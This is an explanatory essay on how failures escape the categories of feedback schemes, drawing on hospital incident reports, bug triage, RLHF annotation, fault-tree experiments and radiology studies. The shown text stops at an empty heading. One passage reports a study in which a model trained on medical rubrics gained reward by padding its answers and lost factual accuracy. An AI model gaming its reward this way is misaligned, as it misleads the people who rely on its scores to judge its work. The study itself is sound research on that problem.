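# Failures That Fall Outside the Categories of a Feedback Scheme

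## How feedback schemes sort failures into categories

A feedback scheme is a procedure that records how a system failed so that people, or a training algorithm, can correct it. Hospitals use such schemes for accidents to patients, software companies for bugs, and AI companies for bad answers from language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. Most schemes sort failures using a taxonomy, which is a fixed set of labels. Some failures fit none of the labels, and what happens to them depends on how they reach the people who could correct them.

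The route from a failure to a response has six steps. A failure occurs, somebody notices it, somebody records it, an annotator (the person or model that assigns the labels) labels it, somebody counts the labels, and somebody acts on the counts. The US federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2024) coordinates the Common Formats, a set of standard reporting forms. When a patient falls in a hospital that uses them, a nurse who sees it files a report under "Fall", and a patient safety organisation pools the report with others so that staff can look for patterns and reduce the risk. Mozilla's *Triage for Bugzilla* sets out the procedure for the Firefox browser's bug tracker. A user reports a crash under the component that seems to be at fault, a triage owner sets its severity, and managers review the severe bugs still open at the end of a release cycle. *Training language models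 to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the process at OpenAI. When a model invents a fact, a contractor ticks "hallucination" on a form and ranks the answer below competing answers. The company tallies the ticks to compare models and trains on the rankings.

The last case involves a reward model, which is trained on human ratings and produces scores for training another model. A judge model is a language model that evaluates or labels another model's output in place of an annotator.

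An unlisted failure fits no category in the scheme in use. An unnamed failure belongs to a type that nobody has yet described. Every unnamed failure is therefore unlisted, but many unlisted failures already have a suitable name on another organisation's list. Coverage is the share of all failures that fit a category in the scheme. It is hard to measure because the total includes failures that nobody recorded.

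How well a list covers the failures depends partly on how it was written. A top-down list comes from theory, policy or law, before anyone examines the failures. In bottom-up coding, researchers read the failures first, describe each in free text and group the descriptions into categories. They usually continue until saturation, when reading more cases stops producing new categories. They can collect failures from ordinary use or through red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses.

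### Why organisations use fixed lists

Free text can describe any failure, but it cannot be added up. AHRQ divides its hospital forms into structured fields, which analysts can sort and total within a hospital or across the country, and narrative fields, which hold the detail a hospital needs to understand a single event but "cannot be aggregated". US law also favours standard categories, because it requires patient safety organisations to collect reports in a way that permits valid comparison of similar cases, as far as is practical. Comparison over time depends even more on standard categories. A category added this year has no figures for last year, which is a good reason to leave an imperfect list unchanged.

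Fixed labels also let an organisation measure how often its annotators agree, which is harder when they describe failures in their own words. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI's training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. High agreement is evidence that annotators apply a scheme in the same way, but not that the scheme covers every failure, because two careful annotators can choose the same nearest label for a failure that has no label of its own.

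The newest reason is automation, since a computer can turn a fixed list into a number and train on it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which each question comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is the total weight of the desired criteria that the answer meets, plus the weight of the undesired ones that it avoids, divided by the weight of all the criteria. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for stating the dose and 2 for not recommending a dangerous combination. An answer that does all three earns 10/10, even if it also cites a clinical trial that never took place. An unlisted failure has a weight of zero, so avoiding it does not increase the reward that the algorithm maximises.

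Something like this happened in the experiment, which trained a model on medical questions with an accurate judge model. A panel of three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the answers the model gave before this training on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness and 2.91 in conciseness. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this is because a rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain, but can hardly list all the ways it might be bloated, tangential or subtly false. The evidence for that explanation is correlational, and the panel consisted of models, not doctors. Still, the reversal is large, and the problem remains open.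 *Eat Your Precision* (October 2026) describes rubric training as still vulnerable to incomplete specifications, and proposes checking each piece of an answer for necessity and factual correctness instead of relying on ever longer rubrics.

### Bowker and Star on leftover categories

The main theoretical account of why lists leave things out is older than any of these AI systems. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star define a classification system as "a set of boxes" into which people put things to do some kind of work. An ideal system would sort by consistent principles, put each thing in only one category, and have a category for everything in its domain. Bowker and Star studied classifications of diseases, nursing work and race, among others. They found no working system that met these requirements and doubted that any could.

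Lists are often incomplete because adding a known anomaly to the records would be too difficult politically or bureaucratically. A form with 20,000 boxes would be complete but practically unusable. The original International Classification of Diseases, the list governments use to compare causes of death, had about 200 entries because the census sheets of the time could hold no more. Bowker and Star also describe how a list can become self-confirming, which they call convergence. If doctors record only the physical signs of illness and offer only physical treatments, the records will contain no evidence that an illness has any other kind of cause.

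Star and Bowker (2007), in *Enacting silence*, define residual categories as those that a given classification system cannot formally represent. The term covers more than catch-all labels such as "other" or "miscellaneous", which are for whatever fits nowhere else. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, lists some of the catch-all labels used on official forms, including "none of the above", "don't know", "incoherent" and "not elsewhere specified", and points out that a single label can cover many different things. For example, "none of the above" may conceal something undiscovered or something the respondent is ashamed to say.

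Star's main example is the early spread of AIDS. In San Francisco in the late 1970s, Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer that doctors knew mostly from elderly men of Jewish or Eastern European heritage, began to appear in younger, previously healthy men. AIDS had no name yet, and one of its first names, "gay-related immune deficiency", did not fit health workers who had caught the disease or patients who had caught it from blood transfusions. According to Star, their cases remained "not elsewhere categorized" for several years. A named category can still leave out some failures if the name describes only the first cases people noticed.

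### What an unlisted failure is not

Four other problems look much like an unlisted failure in the records, and each has a different remedy.

One kind of failure is the ordinary labelling mistake, where the right label existed but the annotator chose another. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports that judge models often spotted a real problem in a text but put it in the wrong category, for example by marking a contradictory statement as incoherent. Such mistakes are common among people too. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found label errors in 6% to 21% of the examples in existing datasets. Better annotators can remedy these mistakes. In the rubric experiment, the share of newly rewarded criteria that the reference panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% over the medical training run with a weak judge model, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. Yet Mahmoud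 and colleagues obtained their reversal of preferences with the strong judge, so applying a list accurately does not make up for what the list omits.

A rare failure still falls within a scheme if its type is listed. OpenAI's form asked for an overall quality score and the answers to eleven yes-or-no questions, and several of the categories came up too seldom for the company to find statistically significant differences between its models. More data would help with this, but a new category would not. Rarity can, however, keep a type off the list. The official classification of occupations in Australia and New Zealand leaves out those that are not numerically significant. Star observes that this rule would exclude "Prime Minister", and that a similar rule for diseases would exclude rare cases of bubonic plague.

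A category can also be too vague for annotators to apply. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI at first asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. OpenAI replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. This presumably made the labels more reliable, but it may also have left some harms outside the categories, since a vague category can cover harms that nobody foresaw.

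Finally, an annotator may be unable to perceive the failure at all. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI to criticise other models' answers, and these critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". A box for factual errors is no use to someone who does not see the error. (The critics also reported some bugs that did not exist, so their findings needed checking in turn.)

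### Where unlisted failures end up

Annotators can miss a failure that the scheme doesn't list because they are looking for something else. This differs from the case of the "flawless" answers, where the annotator could not have detected the failure. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) cautions that taxonomies can draw action to some issues over others. Officials sometimes count on that effect. According to a letter from CMS, the US agency for Medicare and Medicaid, government inspectors wanted a list of event types to guide what hospitals report internally, because the standard forms alone did not give a broad enough understanding of what could go wrong.

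An annotator may also record a failure that fits no category under the nearest available label, which makes it a misfiled failure. This can happen through carelessness, but also because many forms require an entry and people consider a label's consequences when they choose it. Bowker and Star describe an academic who discussed with her psychoanalyst each year which diagnosis to give her insurer. It had to sound serious without carrying a stigma, and they settled on obsessive-compulsive. A statistician who later counted such forms would have no way of knowing that the diagnosis was chosen for these reasons.

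A catch-all category is more accurate for failures that fit no specific category. American Data Network's *Top 10 Patient Safety “Other” Event Subcategories* puts "Other" at 43% of all events over four years at one patient safety organisation. A catch-all can also collect failures that do have a proper label. According to Mozilla's *BMO Documentation*, users who don't know which component is at fault select "General". A program then moves the report to another component if its confidence in the match is high enough, and volunteers also move reports by hand. This works well for reports that belong under a listed component, but it could move a report that fits none of them out of "General" and into the wrong component.

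The last possibility is that the failure survives only in free text, where a patient reader could find it but no count includes it.

A made-up example shows how these outcomes affect the figures. Suppose a system fails 60 times in a month. Forty of the failures fit the list, and annotators record all of them correctly. The other 20 are unlisted.

| What happened to the failure | Number | Where it appears on the dashboard |
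|---|---|---|
| Fits the list, correctly recorded | 40 | Under the right label |
| Unlisted, unnoticed | 8 | Nowhere |
| Unlisted, misfiled | 6 | Under a wrong label |
| Unlisted, put in the catch-all | 5 | Under "other" |
| Unlisted, only in free text | 1 | Nowhere |

The named categories cover 40 of the 60 failures, or 67%. The dashboard shows only 51 failures, with 5 of them, about 10%, under "other", so a manager who reads it will probably conclude that the named categories cover about 90%. The counts in those categories are also too high, since they include 46 failures and only 40 belong there.

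Now suppose that the manager persuades annotators to stop forcing failures into the nearest category. The six misfiled failures move to "other", which more than doubles to 11 of 51, or 22%. "Other" has grown because the records are more accurate, although the list of categories is no worse, so a growing catch-all does not prove that coverage is getting worse. A small catch-all does not prove good coverage either, because splitting it up can make it look smaller than it is. The occupational classification that Star discusses had 77 separate "not elsewhere classified" categories, each of which might look small on its own.

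A more direct test is to have annotators describe failures before they see the list of categories. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applied this test to 200 failed runs of systems in which several language models work together. Three annotators per run described what had gone wrong without seeing the taxonomy, and the researchers then checked how many of the descriptions fit its labels. The annotators saw and applied the labels only after that. In the example above, running this test on every failure that somebody had noticed would reveal the six misfiled failures, the five under "other" and the one in free text. It would put coverage at 40 out of 52, or 77%, which is much closer to the truth than 90% but still too high, because the test cannot find the eight failures that were never recorded.

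## Experiments on what a checklist hides from its users

The manager in the made-up example looked at a dashboard and greatly overestimated the share of failures that its named categories covered. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, of Decision Research in Oregon, published experiments on this kind of judgement. They showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, left out half of the main causes for some participants, and measured how far those participants' estimates allowed for the missing causes.

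### The car that would not start

The diagram was a fault tree, which engineers use to work out how a system could fail. The failure is at the top, its main causes branch off below, and each branch divides into more specific causes. Engineers draw such trees for systems like nuclear waste stores, which are too new to have accident statistics. The car tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh labelled "All Other Problems".

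*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports an experiment in which participants imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car would not start. They estimated how many of the delays belonged to each branch of a tree of possible causes. Ninety-three people saw the full tree, 29 saw one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Every group's instructions included the statement that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

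People who saw the full tree assigned 39.0% to starting, ignition and mischief combined, and 7.8% to "All Other Problems". If the group that did not see those three branches had kept the missing causes in mind, it would have assigned the sum, 46.8%, to "All Other Problems", but it actually assigned 14.0%.

| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | Without starting, ignition, mischief (29) | Without battery, fuel, engine (26) |
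|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Catch-all share consistent with the full tree | – | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The 29 people in the middle column moved about 6 of the 39 missing percentage points into the catch-all, and the 26 in the last column moved about 15 of 53. The rest went to the branches they could still see. On average, the people in the middle column answered almost as if cars never failed for the missing reasons. Their figures are close to those produced by deleting the three branches from the full tree and scaling the remainder up to 100%, which gives 43.2% for the battery, 31.6% for fuel, 12.4% for the engine and 12.8% for the catch-all.

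The 46.8% figure comes from the answers of the people given the full tree, not from measured frequencies, and those people may themselves have been wrong about cars. The comparison shows that the choice of list changed the estimates, but it doesn't show which list produced the better ones.

In a second study, Slovic and his colleagues got the same result and also found that people with a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start, counting all causes. This may be the more worrying finding for someone overseeing a system, since a short list could make the whole system seem more reliable than a long one would.

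Experience reduced the error but did not remove it. The psychologists repeated the experiment with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of work. Thirteen mechanics saw the full tree, and their answers implied that the catch-all should get 44.1% once the starting, ignition and mischief branches were gone. The 16 who saw that pruned tree gave it 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into the catch-all, compared with 16% for ordinary participants given the same tree, although with groups this small the size of their advantage is uncertain. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports a similar pattern, in which people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased but still did not adjust completely.

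Engineers have also overlooked causes of failure in systems much more dangerous than cars. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables that controlled several safety systems ran so close together that a single fire damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. A list that treats each system's failure separately can easily omit a cause that disables all of them at once.

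### Why people underestimate what is missing

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for the car results, and each would call for a different remedy.

One explanation is availability, the tendency to judge an event as frequent if examples come to mind easily. In another study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, which actually killed about 11 times as many. Pruning a branch folds causes that the tree had spelled out into one vague phrase. The words "ignition system" may remind a reader of faulty spark plugs, while "all other problems" suggests nothing in particular. *Support Theory* (1994) generalizes this: people judge an event more probable when its parts are spelled out, and less probable when the alternatives to it are spelled out.

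Another explanation is that the categories are ambiguous. Hirt and Castellan (1988) argued in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm* that people widen the remaining categories to include causes from the missing ones. If a thief siphons off the petrol, the cause could be mischief or the fuel system, and someone who cannot see a mischief branch may reasonably choose fuel. On this account, people remember the cause but misfile it, so some of the apparent error would come from how the psychologists drew the categories.

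People may also trust the list. They might assume that whoever drew up an official-looking diagram would not have left out anything important.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate these three explanations. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed which causes people could think of and how they sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem. Ambiguity in the causes or categories added to the problem wherever a tree's designers could not remove it. Participants had clear ideas about what a credible fault tree looked like, but Russo and Kolzow could trace none of the underestimation to credibility.

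*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) later proposed that people begin by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. Each category would start at about 14% in the full car tree, which had seven categories, and at 25% in each pruned tree, which had four. That 25% is far below the 46.8% or 61.1% that the catch-all should have received. Equal starting shares cannot fully explain the result, because both groups gave the catch-all less than 25%, so they must also have believed that other problems were fairly rare.

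The best evidence for this explanation comes from questions where people can hardly forget any of the possibilities. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, describe a 2003 experiment that asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both questions describe the same event, but the first wording suggests two outcomes and the second suggests seven. On questions of this type, 49% of answers matched an equal split among all the possibilities when the wording brought them to mind, compared with 19% when the wording suggested two outcomes. Availability is a poor explanation for this difference because people already know all seven days of the week.

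Ding and Feldman repeated most of the 2003 studies in a preregistered replication with 603 Americans. They found a weaker effect in most of the scenarios, but no consistent support for it in one of the original questions or in a study where people chose between a riskier and a safer option. The effect is probably real, but it depends on the task. Fox and Clemen found that it shrank as people's knowledge of the subject grew, but still appeared among leading experts in decision analysis. They also concluded that availability, ambiguity and the wish to go along with the experimenter could not fully explain it.

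These findings are compatible, because a person can fail to think of one missing cause, stretch a neighbouring category to cover another, and start from equal shares, all in the same task. Examples of omitted failures might help with availability, and clearer definitions with ambiguity, but neither would remove the influence of the number of categories. In *Fault Trees* (2012), a reprint of the 1978 paper, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein report that people gave a branch more weight when the tree showed it as two branches. A taxonomy with six labels for offensive language and one for factual errors might therefore lead readers to expect mostly offensive language, whatever the system does.

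Asking people to list further failures before they estimate how many the categories miss can lower their estimates instead of raising them. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* describes an experiment in which people who came up with more reasons for a failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who came up with fewer. Producing more reasons felt harder, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that other problems were uncommon. In further experiments, it was mainly people who knew little about the subject who relied on ease in this way, while those who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled. Asking novices for ten unlisted failures may therefore be worse than asking them for two.

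### Looking for one thing and missing another

Participants in the car experiments estimated how often things go wrong without examining a car. An annotator has a particular failure in front of them and can in principle notice it even if it is not on the list. Experiments with radiologists come closer to the annotator's situation.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. The last scan contained an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not report seeing it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at its location. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while concentrating on a task. None of the untrained people who did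 the same task saw the gorilla, so expertise may have helped a little.

Radiologists have no professional reason to look for a gorilla, so a follow-up experiment used medical abnormalities instead. In *The Invisible Breast Cancer* (Williams et al., 2021), 50 radiologists searched scans for lung nodules, and the final scan also showed a 9.1-centimetre breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Of these radiologists, 66% missed the mass and 30% missed the lymph nodes. Among another 30 radiologists who searched for a broader range of abnormalities, only 3% missed the mass and 10% missed the lymph nodes. Neither experience nor skill at finding nodules predicted who would miss the unexpected findings.

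These figures suggest that much of the blindness came from the narrow instruction, since radiologists given a broader one saw nearly everything. The comparison is weaker than a single randomised experiment would be, because the second group was tested in a later study, but a gap between 66% and 3% is hard to explain by differences between the groups.

Narrow lists also have advantages, which is why surgeons and pilots use them. Arriaga and colleagues (2013), in *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, had 17 operating-room teams manage 106 simulated emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest during surgery. Each team had checklists for half of its scenarios, chosen at random, and worked from memory in the others. The teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with the checklists and 23% without them. Because every team worked both ways, differences in skill between teams cannot explain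 the result. However, the trial measured whether teams carried out known steps, and a team that already knows what has gone wrong has less need to notice something unexpected. The trial is good evidence that a checklist helps people carry out the steps on it, but it does not show whether the same checklist makes them miss other things.

### Annotators with a menu of labels

The car experiments apply most directly to the people who write a category list or read its totals. Like the participants, they have to judge how many failures fall outside the categories without seeing them. An annotator who labels one failure at a time makes a different judgement, but could still misfile a failure because of ambiguity similar to what Russo and Kolzow found in fault trees.

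The radiology results apply better to annotators, with some differences. A menu of labels doesn't limit annotators to searching for one thing, and a menu of thirty labels might even work like the broader instruction that helped radiologists find the mass. Reading a chatbot's answer also differs from scanning an image, because a reader usually has to take in every sentence to understand the text. The rates of 83% and 66% therefore don't indicate how many unlisted failures annotators overlook.

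All of these tasks were also short. Annotators may work with a scheme for weeks, see the same odd failure several times and change their criteria as they read. The experiments gave participants little chance to do this.

The car task had no free-text field, which might have helped people who remembered a cause but found no branch for it. Such a field would have done little for the radiologists, because most did not mention the gorilla even when Drew and colleagues asked them afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual.

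A second reviewer would have helped more, but how much depends on their instructions. Suppose two radiologists search only for nodules, and each independently has a 66% chance of missing the breast mass. Both will miss it about 44% of the time. If the second radiologist searches more broadly and has a 3% chance of missing it, that figure falls to about 2%. Similarly, a second annotator using the same list of categories can catch labelling mistakes, but one who reads the failures without the list is more likely to find what it leaves out.

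## Hospital incident reports and the category "Other"

People who saw a pruned car tree put less than a quarter of breakdowns under "All Other Problems". In the national database of US hospital safety reports, the equivalent label, "Other", was the largest category every year from 2013 to 2022 and held roughly half of all reports. Some of those reports describe failures that the national form has no category for, while others had a suitable label that was lost before they reached the database.

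### Nine event types and a remainder

AHRQ's Common Formats divide hospital events into nine types: blood products, devices and supplies, falls, infections acquired during care, medication, childbirth, pressure ulcers (bedsores), surgery or anaesthesia, and venous thromboembolism (a blood clot in a vein). For every event, staff answer general questions, such as where it happened and how badly it hurt the patient. Each type has its own module of further questions, so a report about a fall also records the type of injury. An event that belongs to none of the nine goes under "Other", which has no module, so almost all the detail about it is in the narrative, if staff wrote one.

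AHRQ's *Network of Patient Safety Databases Chartbook, 2023* (2023) covers about 2.26 million events. The share under "Other" ranged from 43.0% to 59.4% (76,227 of 128,371 reports). AHRQ gives the counts behind the lower figure as 48,808 of 103,392, which is 47.2%, so either the percentage or one of the counts is a misprint. "Other" is the largest type either way, because medication, the next largest, never exceeded 26.9%.

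Staff chose "Other" even more often for contributing factors, using it in 81.4% of the 691,719 reports that gave one. *Co-producing a safe mobility and falls informatics platform*, the plan for a study of hospital falls, offers a likely reason. Its literature review found that reporters rarely tick the boxes for contributing factors because the taxonomies seldom reflect how several factors combine.

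AHRQ gives three explanations for the number of events under "Other". First, many hospitals record events in their own software, and their categories must then be translated into the national ones. If the software has no fields that match the national medication module, a medication error can arrive as "Other". Second, some reports concern problems that no module covers. The rest are administrative matters that hospitals should not have sent. Better translation would fix the first problem and a new category would fix the second, so the size of each group matters. However, AHRQ collected no structured data on "Other" reports and could not analyse them in detail.

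*Does one size fit all?* describes a health system in the mid-Atlantic states that sorts its reports into 26 categories. Four of these have no obvious place among the nine national types: staff safety and security (6% of reports), diagnosis (5%), professional conduct (3%) and patient identification (3%). If the system sent all its reports to the national database, about 17% would probably end up under "Other" for this reason alone. Data from one health system cannot show how much of the national "Other" total this gap explains.

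A named category can also receive few reports for reasons unrelated to how often the failure happens. The venous thromboembolism type had only 236 reports by the end of 2022. Infections had 16,726, a number kept down partly because many states and CMS require hospitals to report them through a different federal system. AHRQ excluded both types from the percentages above.

These figures don't measure how often incidents happen, because hospitals choose whether to report them, and the patient safety organisations that collect the reports choose whether to pass them on. AHRQ's *Generic Dashboard*, which counts 3,766,017 events from 2010 to 2025, warns that the database is not a representative sample. "Other" could jump simply because a large hospital group with incompatible software had started contributing reports.

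The 2026 edition of AHRQ's *NPSD Chartbooks* draws on 3,087,813 such reports dated 2016 to 2025. AHRQ recently drew a random sample of 57,234 "Other" reports from a single year, so the category remains large in absolute terms.

### What staff do not report

The World Health Organization (WHO) developed a broader list, the International Classification for Patient Safety, so that hospitals and countries could compare incidents. Its thirteen incident types include several that the Common Formats lack, such as staff behaviour, clinical administration, documentation, and shortages of staff or beds. Diagnosis falls under "clinical process/procedure".

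de Feijter, de Grave and colleagues (2012), in *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals*, applied this list to three sources of information from one Dutch academic hospital with 700 beds. They classified the staff's incident reports and the patients' written complaints from 2007, and the problems that a hospital committee found in the charts of patients who died in 2008. For the chart review, nurses searched all 744 files for signs of harm caused by care. Doctors then examined the suspicious ones and decided whether the harm had been avoidable, as it was for 44 patients. An incident could receive up to three labels.

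| | Staff reports | Patient complaints | Charts of patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 736 | 235 | 44 |
| Labels assigned | 904 | 327 | 51 |
| Diagnosis or assessment | 0.8% | 9.7% | 16% |
| Procedure or treatment | 7.7% | 20.0% | 40% |

A manager who read only the staff reports would have concluded that this hospital rarely got a diagnosis wrong. Staff reported about seven diagnostic problems in a year, while the committee found about eight among the patients who died.

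The gap between 0.8% and 16% does not measure how many diagnostic errors staff failed to report. The charts all belonged to patients who had died, who were probably sicker than most and for whom a wrong diagnosis was more likely to matter. The committee looked only for avoidable injuries, whereas staff could report any incident. The sources also cover different years, and the charts produced only 51 labels, so one diagnostic label more or less would change the 16% by about two percentage points. The complaints are a useful check because they are more numerous and come from the same year as the staff reports, and they too contain a much higher share of diagnostic problems than the staff reports do. But patients have their own reasons for complaining. Rude or inconsiderate behaviour accounted for 22.2% of the labels on their complaints, compared with 0.3% for staff reports.

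De Feijter and colleagues found that every incident fitted one of the WHO list's thirteen types. Diagnostic errors were scarce because staff seldom reported them, not because the list had no place for them. The researchers suggest that doctors may see no point in reporting a mistake they already know about, or may not learn of it until much later. They applied the WHO types afterwards to staff's paper reports, so the study cannot show whether a prompt about diagnosis would have produced more reports.

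A US government review, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, followed the same events through both channels, so it did not have to compare different populations. Investigators at the inspector general's office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) found cases of harm in the medical records of Medicare patients, then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the hospitals had missed 49% of 266 events, and the investigators could not tell whether another 16% had been captured. Severe events were no more likely to have been captured than temporary harm.

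Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and 18% were of a kind the hospital did not normally record. HHS OIG blames narrow definitions for many of these omissions. The definition of harm therefore acts as a category itself, because it determines which events reach the list of types. HHS OIG recommended that AHRQ and CMS create a common taxonomy of patient harm. Both agencies agreed, but HHS OIG still lists the recommendation as unimplemented for each.

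A narrow definition can also distort the reports that staff do file. In England and Wales, staff graded each incident by the harm it caused. Hope, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care*, drew a random sample of 1,000 reports that staff had graded "no harm". They read the narratives of the 388 that concerned injectable drugs for dying patients outside hospital and met their other criteria. In 107 of these (28%), the narrative described harm to the patient or family. The researchers regraded 94 as low harm and 12 as moderate. In the last report, a patient received 15 milligrams of an antipsychotic drug instead of 1.5 and died soon afterwards. The researchers concluded that the error had hastened the death.

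Psychological harm appeared in 43 of the 107 reports, and the official definitions at the time did not explicitly include it. A nurse who graded a family's distress as "no harm" may have been following those definitions correctly. The other 64 described only physical harm, which the scale did cover, so they look more like labelling mistakes or disagreements about what counts as harm. The researchers also used a broader standard than the staff had, under which even a relative's brief distress counted as mild harm. The 28% therefore combines a gap in the scheme with errors in using it. Both have the same practical effect, because hospitals with limited time give less attention to incidents graded "no harm".

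### A form for diagnostic errors

Both remedies for the failure to capture diagnostic errors, a new category and a second source of information, have been tried in the United States. In 2015 the National Academies report *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* drew attention to diagnostic error as a national problem. In 2019 AHRQ began work on a form for reporting such errors.

Researchers had no agreed definition of a diagnostic error. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) traces how the meaning changed. An early definition covered diagnoses that were delayed, wrong or missed, as judged in hindsight. Later researchers asked whether doctors had missed an opportunity to do better with the evidence available at the time, and the National Academies added the failure to tell the patient. AHRQ combined these ideas in a definition that covers any event in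 which doctors missed an opportunity to make an accurate and timely diagnosis, or nobody communicated an accurate one to the patient, whether or not the patient was harmed. Including events without harm avoids the problem that HHS OIG found with narrow definitions of harm.

Suppose that a doctor treats a patient for pneumonia when a blood clot in the lung is causing the symptoms. On a general form, a nurse might report only the patient's sudden transfer to intensive care. On the 15-page diagnostic form that AHRQ (2022) published as version 1.0, the reporter gives the final diagnosis, how it came to light, how long it took and how many medical encounters came before it. The reporter then chooses one encounter where doctors missed an opportunity and identifies the step that failed, such as the patient's history, the physical examination, a laboratory test or a scan. Each step has its own list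 of possible causes, and nearly all of these lists end in "Other".

Filling in such a detailed form properly means reviewing the patient's chart, which takes time and requires somebody who understands diagnosis. Khan and colleagues report that this form and similar tools are still used mainly in research and academic settings. New categories also can't remove doctors' fear of reporting a diagnostic error, which Khan and colleagues link to hospitals often treating such errors as evidence of a doctor's lack of skill.

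Other measures have done more to get the errors reported. On one hospital service, reminders, scheduled time for reflection and monthly progress reports led doctors to report more suspected errors. Hospitals can also search electronic records for warning signs, such as an unexpected return to the emergency department, and then review those patients' charts. Neither method requires a doctor to notice an error and choose the right category for it at the same moment.

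A simpler category might still help. Staff at the mid-Atlantic health system, which has a single label for diagnosis, use it for 5% of reports. Press Ganey's *Safety in 2026* puts delays in diagnosis and treatment at 12.59% of the serious safety events in the company's data, up from 9% a year earlier. These figures show that staff will report diagnostic problems in substantial numbers on a form much shorter than 15 pages. They don't show that having a label increased reporting, and the rise could have several causes.

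### Categories for software failures

Staff noticed and reported problems with health software, such as electronic patient records and programs for ordering drugs, but the WHO list had no suitable incident type for them. Jabin (2024), in *The need for a refined classification system and national incident reporting system*, describes having to put software problems under medical devices when classifying incidents from medical imaging departments. Regulators do the same. Staff in England report around 50,000 incidents a year under "medical device/equipment", and Jabin considers it impractical to pick out the software failures among them. The Common Formats also include health software in their type for devices and supplies.

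These failures are misfiled in the strict sense, and they can mislead the people who act on the counts. A broken infusion pump needs a repair or a recall, but a drug-ordering screen that accepts the same order twice may be working as designed, and every hospital that bought it may have the same problem.

Researchers responded with separate classifications for health software. *Classification of Electronic Health Record–Related Patient Safety Incidents* (Palojoki, Saranto and colleagues, 2021) describes one built at a Finnish university hospital that was replacing its patient record system. Staff filed 82 reports related to the record system in the six months before the change and 501 in the six months after. The researchers started with eight error types from earlier studies, including system downtime, faulty connections between systems, and failure to heed a computer's alert. Experts in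 medicine and in health data then went through seven rounds of classifying the reports independently, discussing their disagreements and revising the list.

The starting list was drawn from studies of older software and had several gaps when applied to the new software. It had no category for problems with the medication section of the record, so the researchers added one. That category took in 89 of the 427 reports they could classify, or about 21%, second only to faulty connections between systems, with 96. They also added a subcategory for entering data during and after downtime, and separated problems with clinical workflow, such as the order in which staff have to do things, from problems with screens that are hard to use. Workflow accounted for another 33 reports.

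The researchers agreed on 97.7% of the final classifications, but that figure probably overstates how well the list would work elsewhere. The people who tested the list had also developed it, using the same reports for both. They had also excluded 74 of the 501 reports, mostly because the text contained too little information to classify. A nurse choosing a label at the end of a shift would not have had the researchers' seven rounds of practice and could not exclude a report.

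Software classifications are still used mostly by researchers, who sort reports after staff have filed them. Jabin argued in 2024 for a dedicated national reporting system for health software, with its own agreed classification, because the existing national systems in Sweden and Britain still treated such software as a kind of medical device. Most of the software classifications also had no category for what limited the damage or what the hospital did to prevent a recurrence.

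### How a new system changed England's figures

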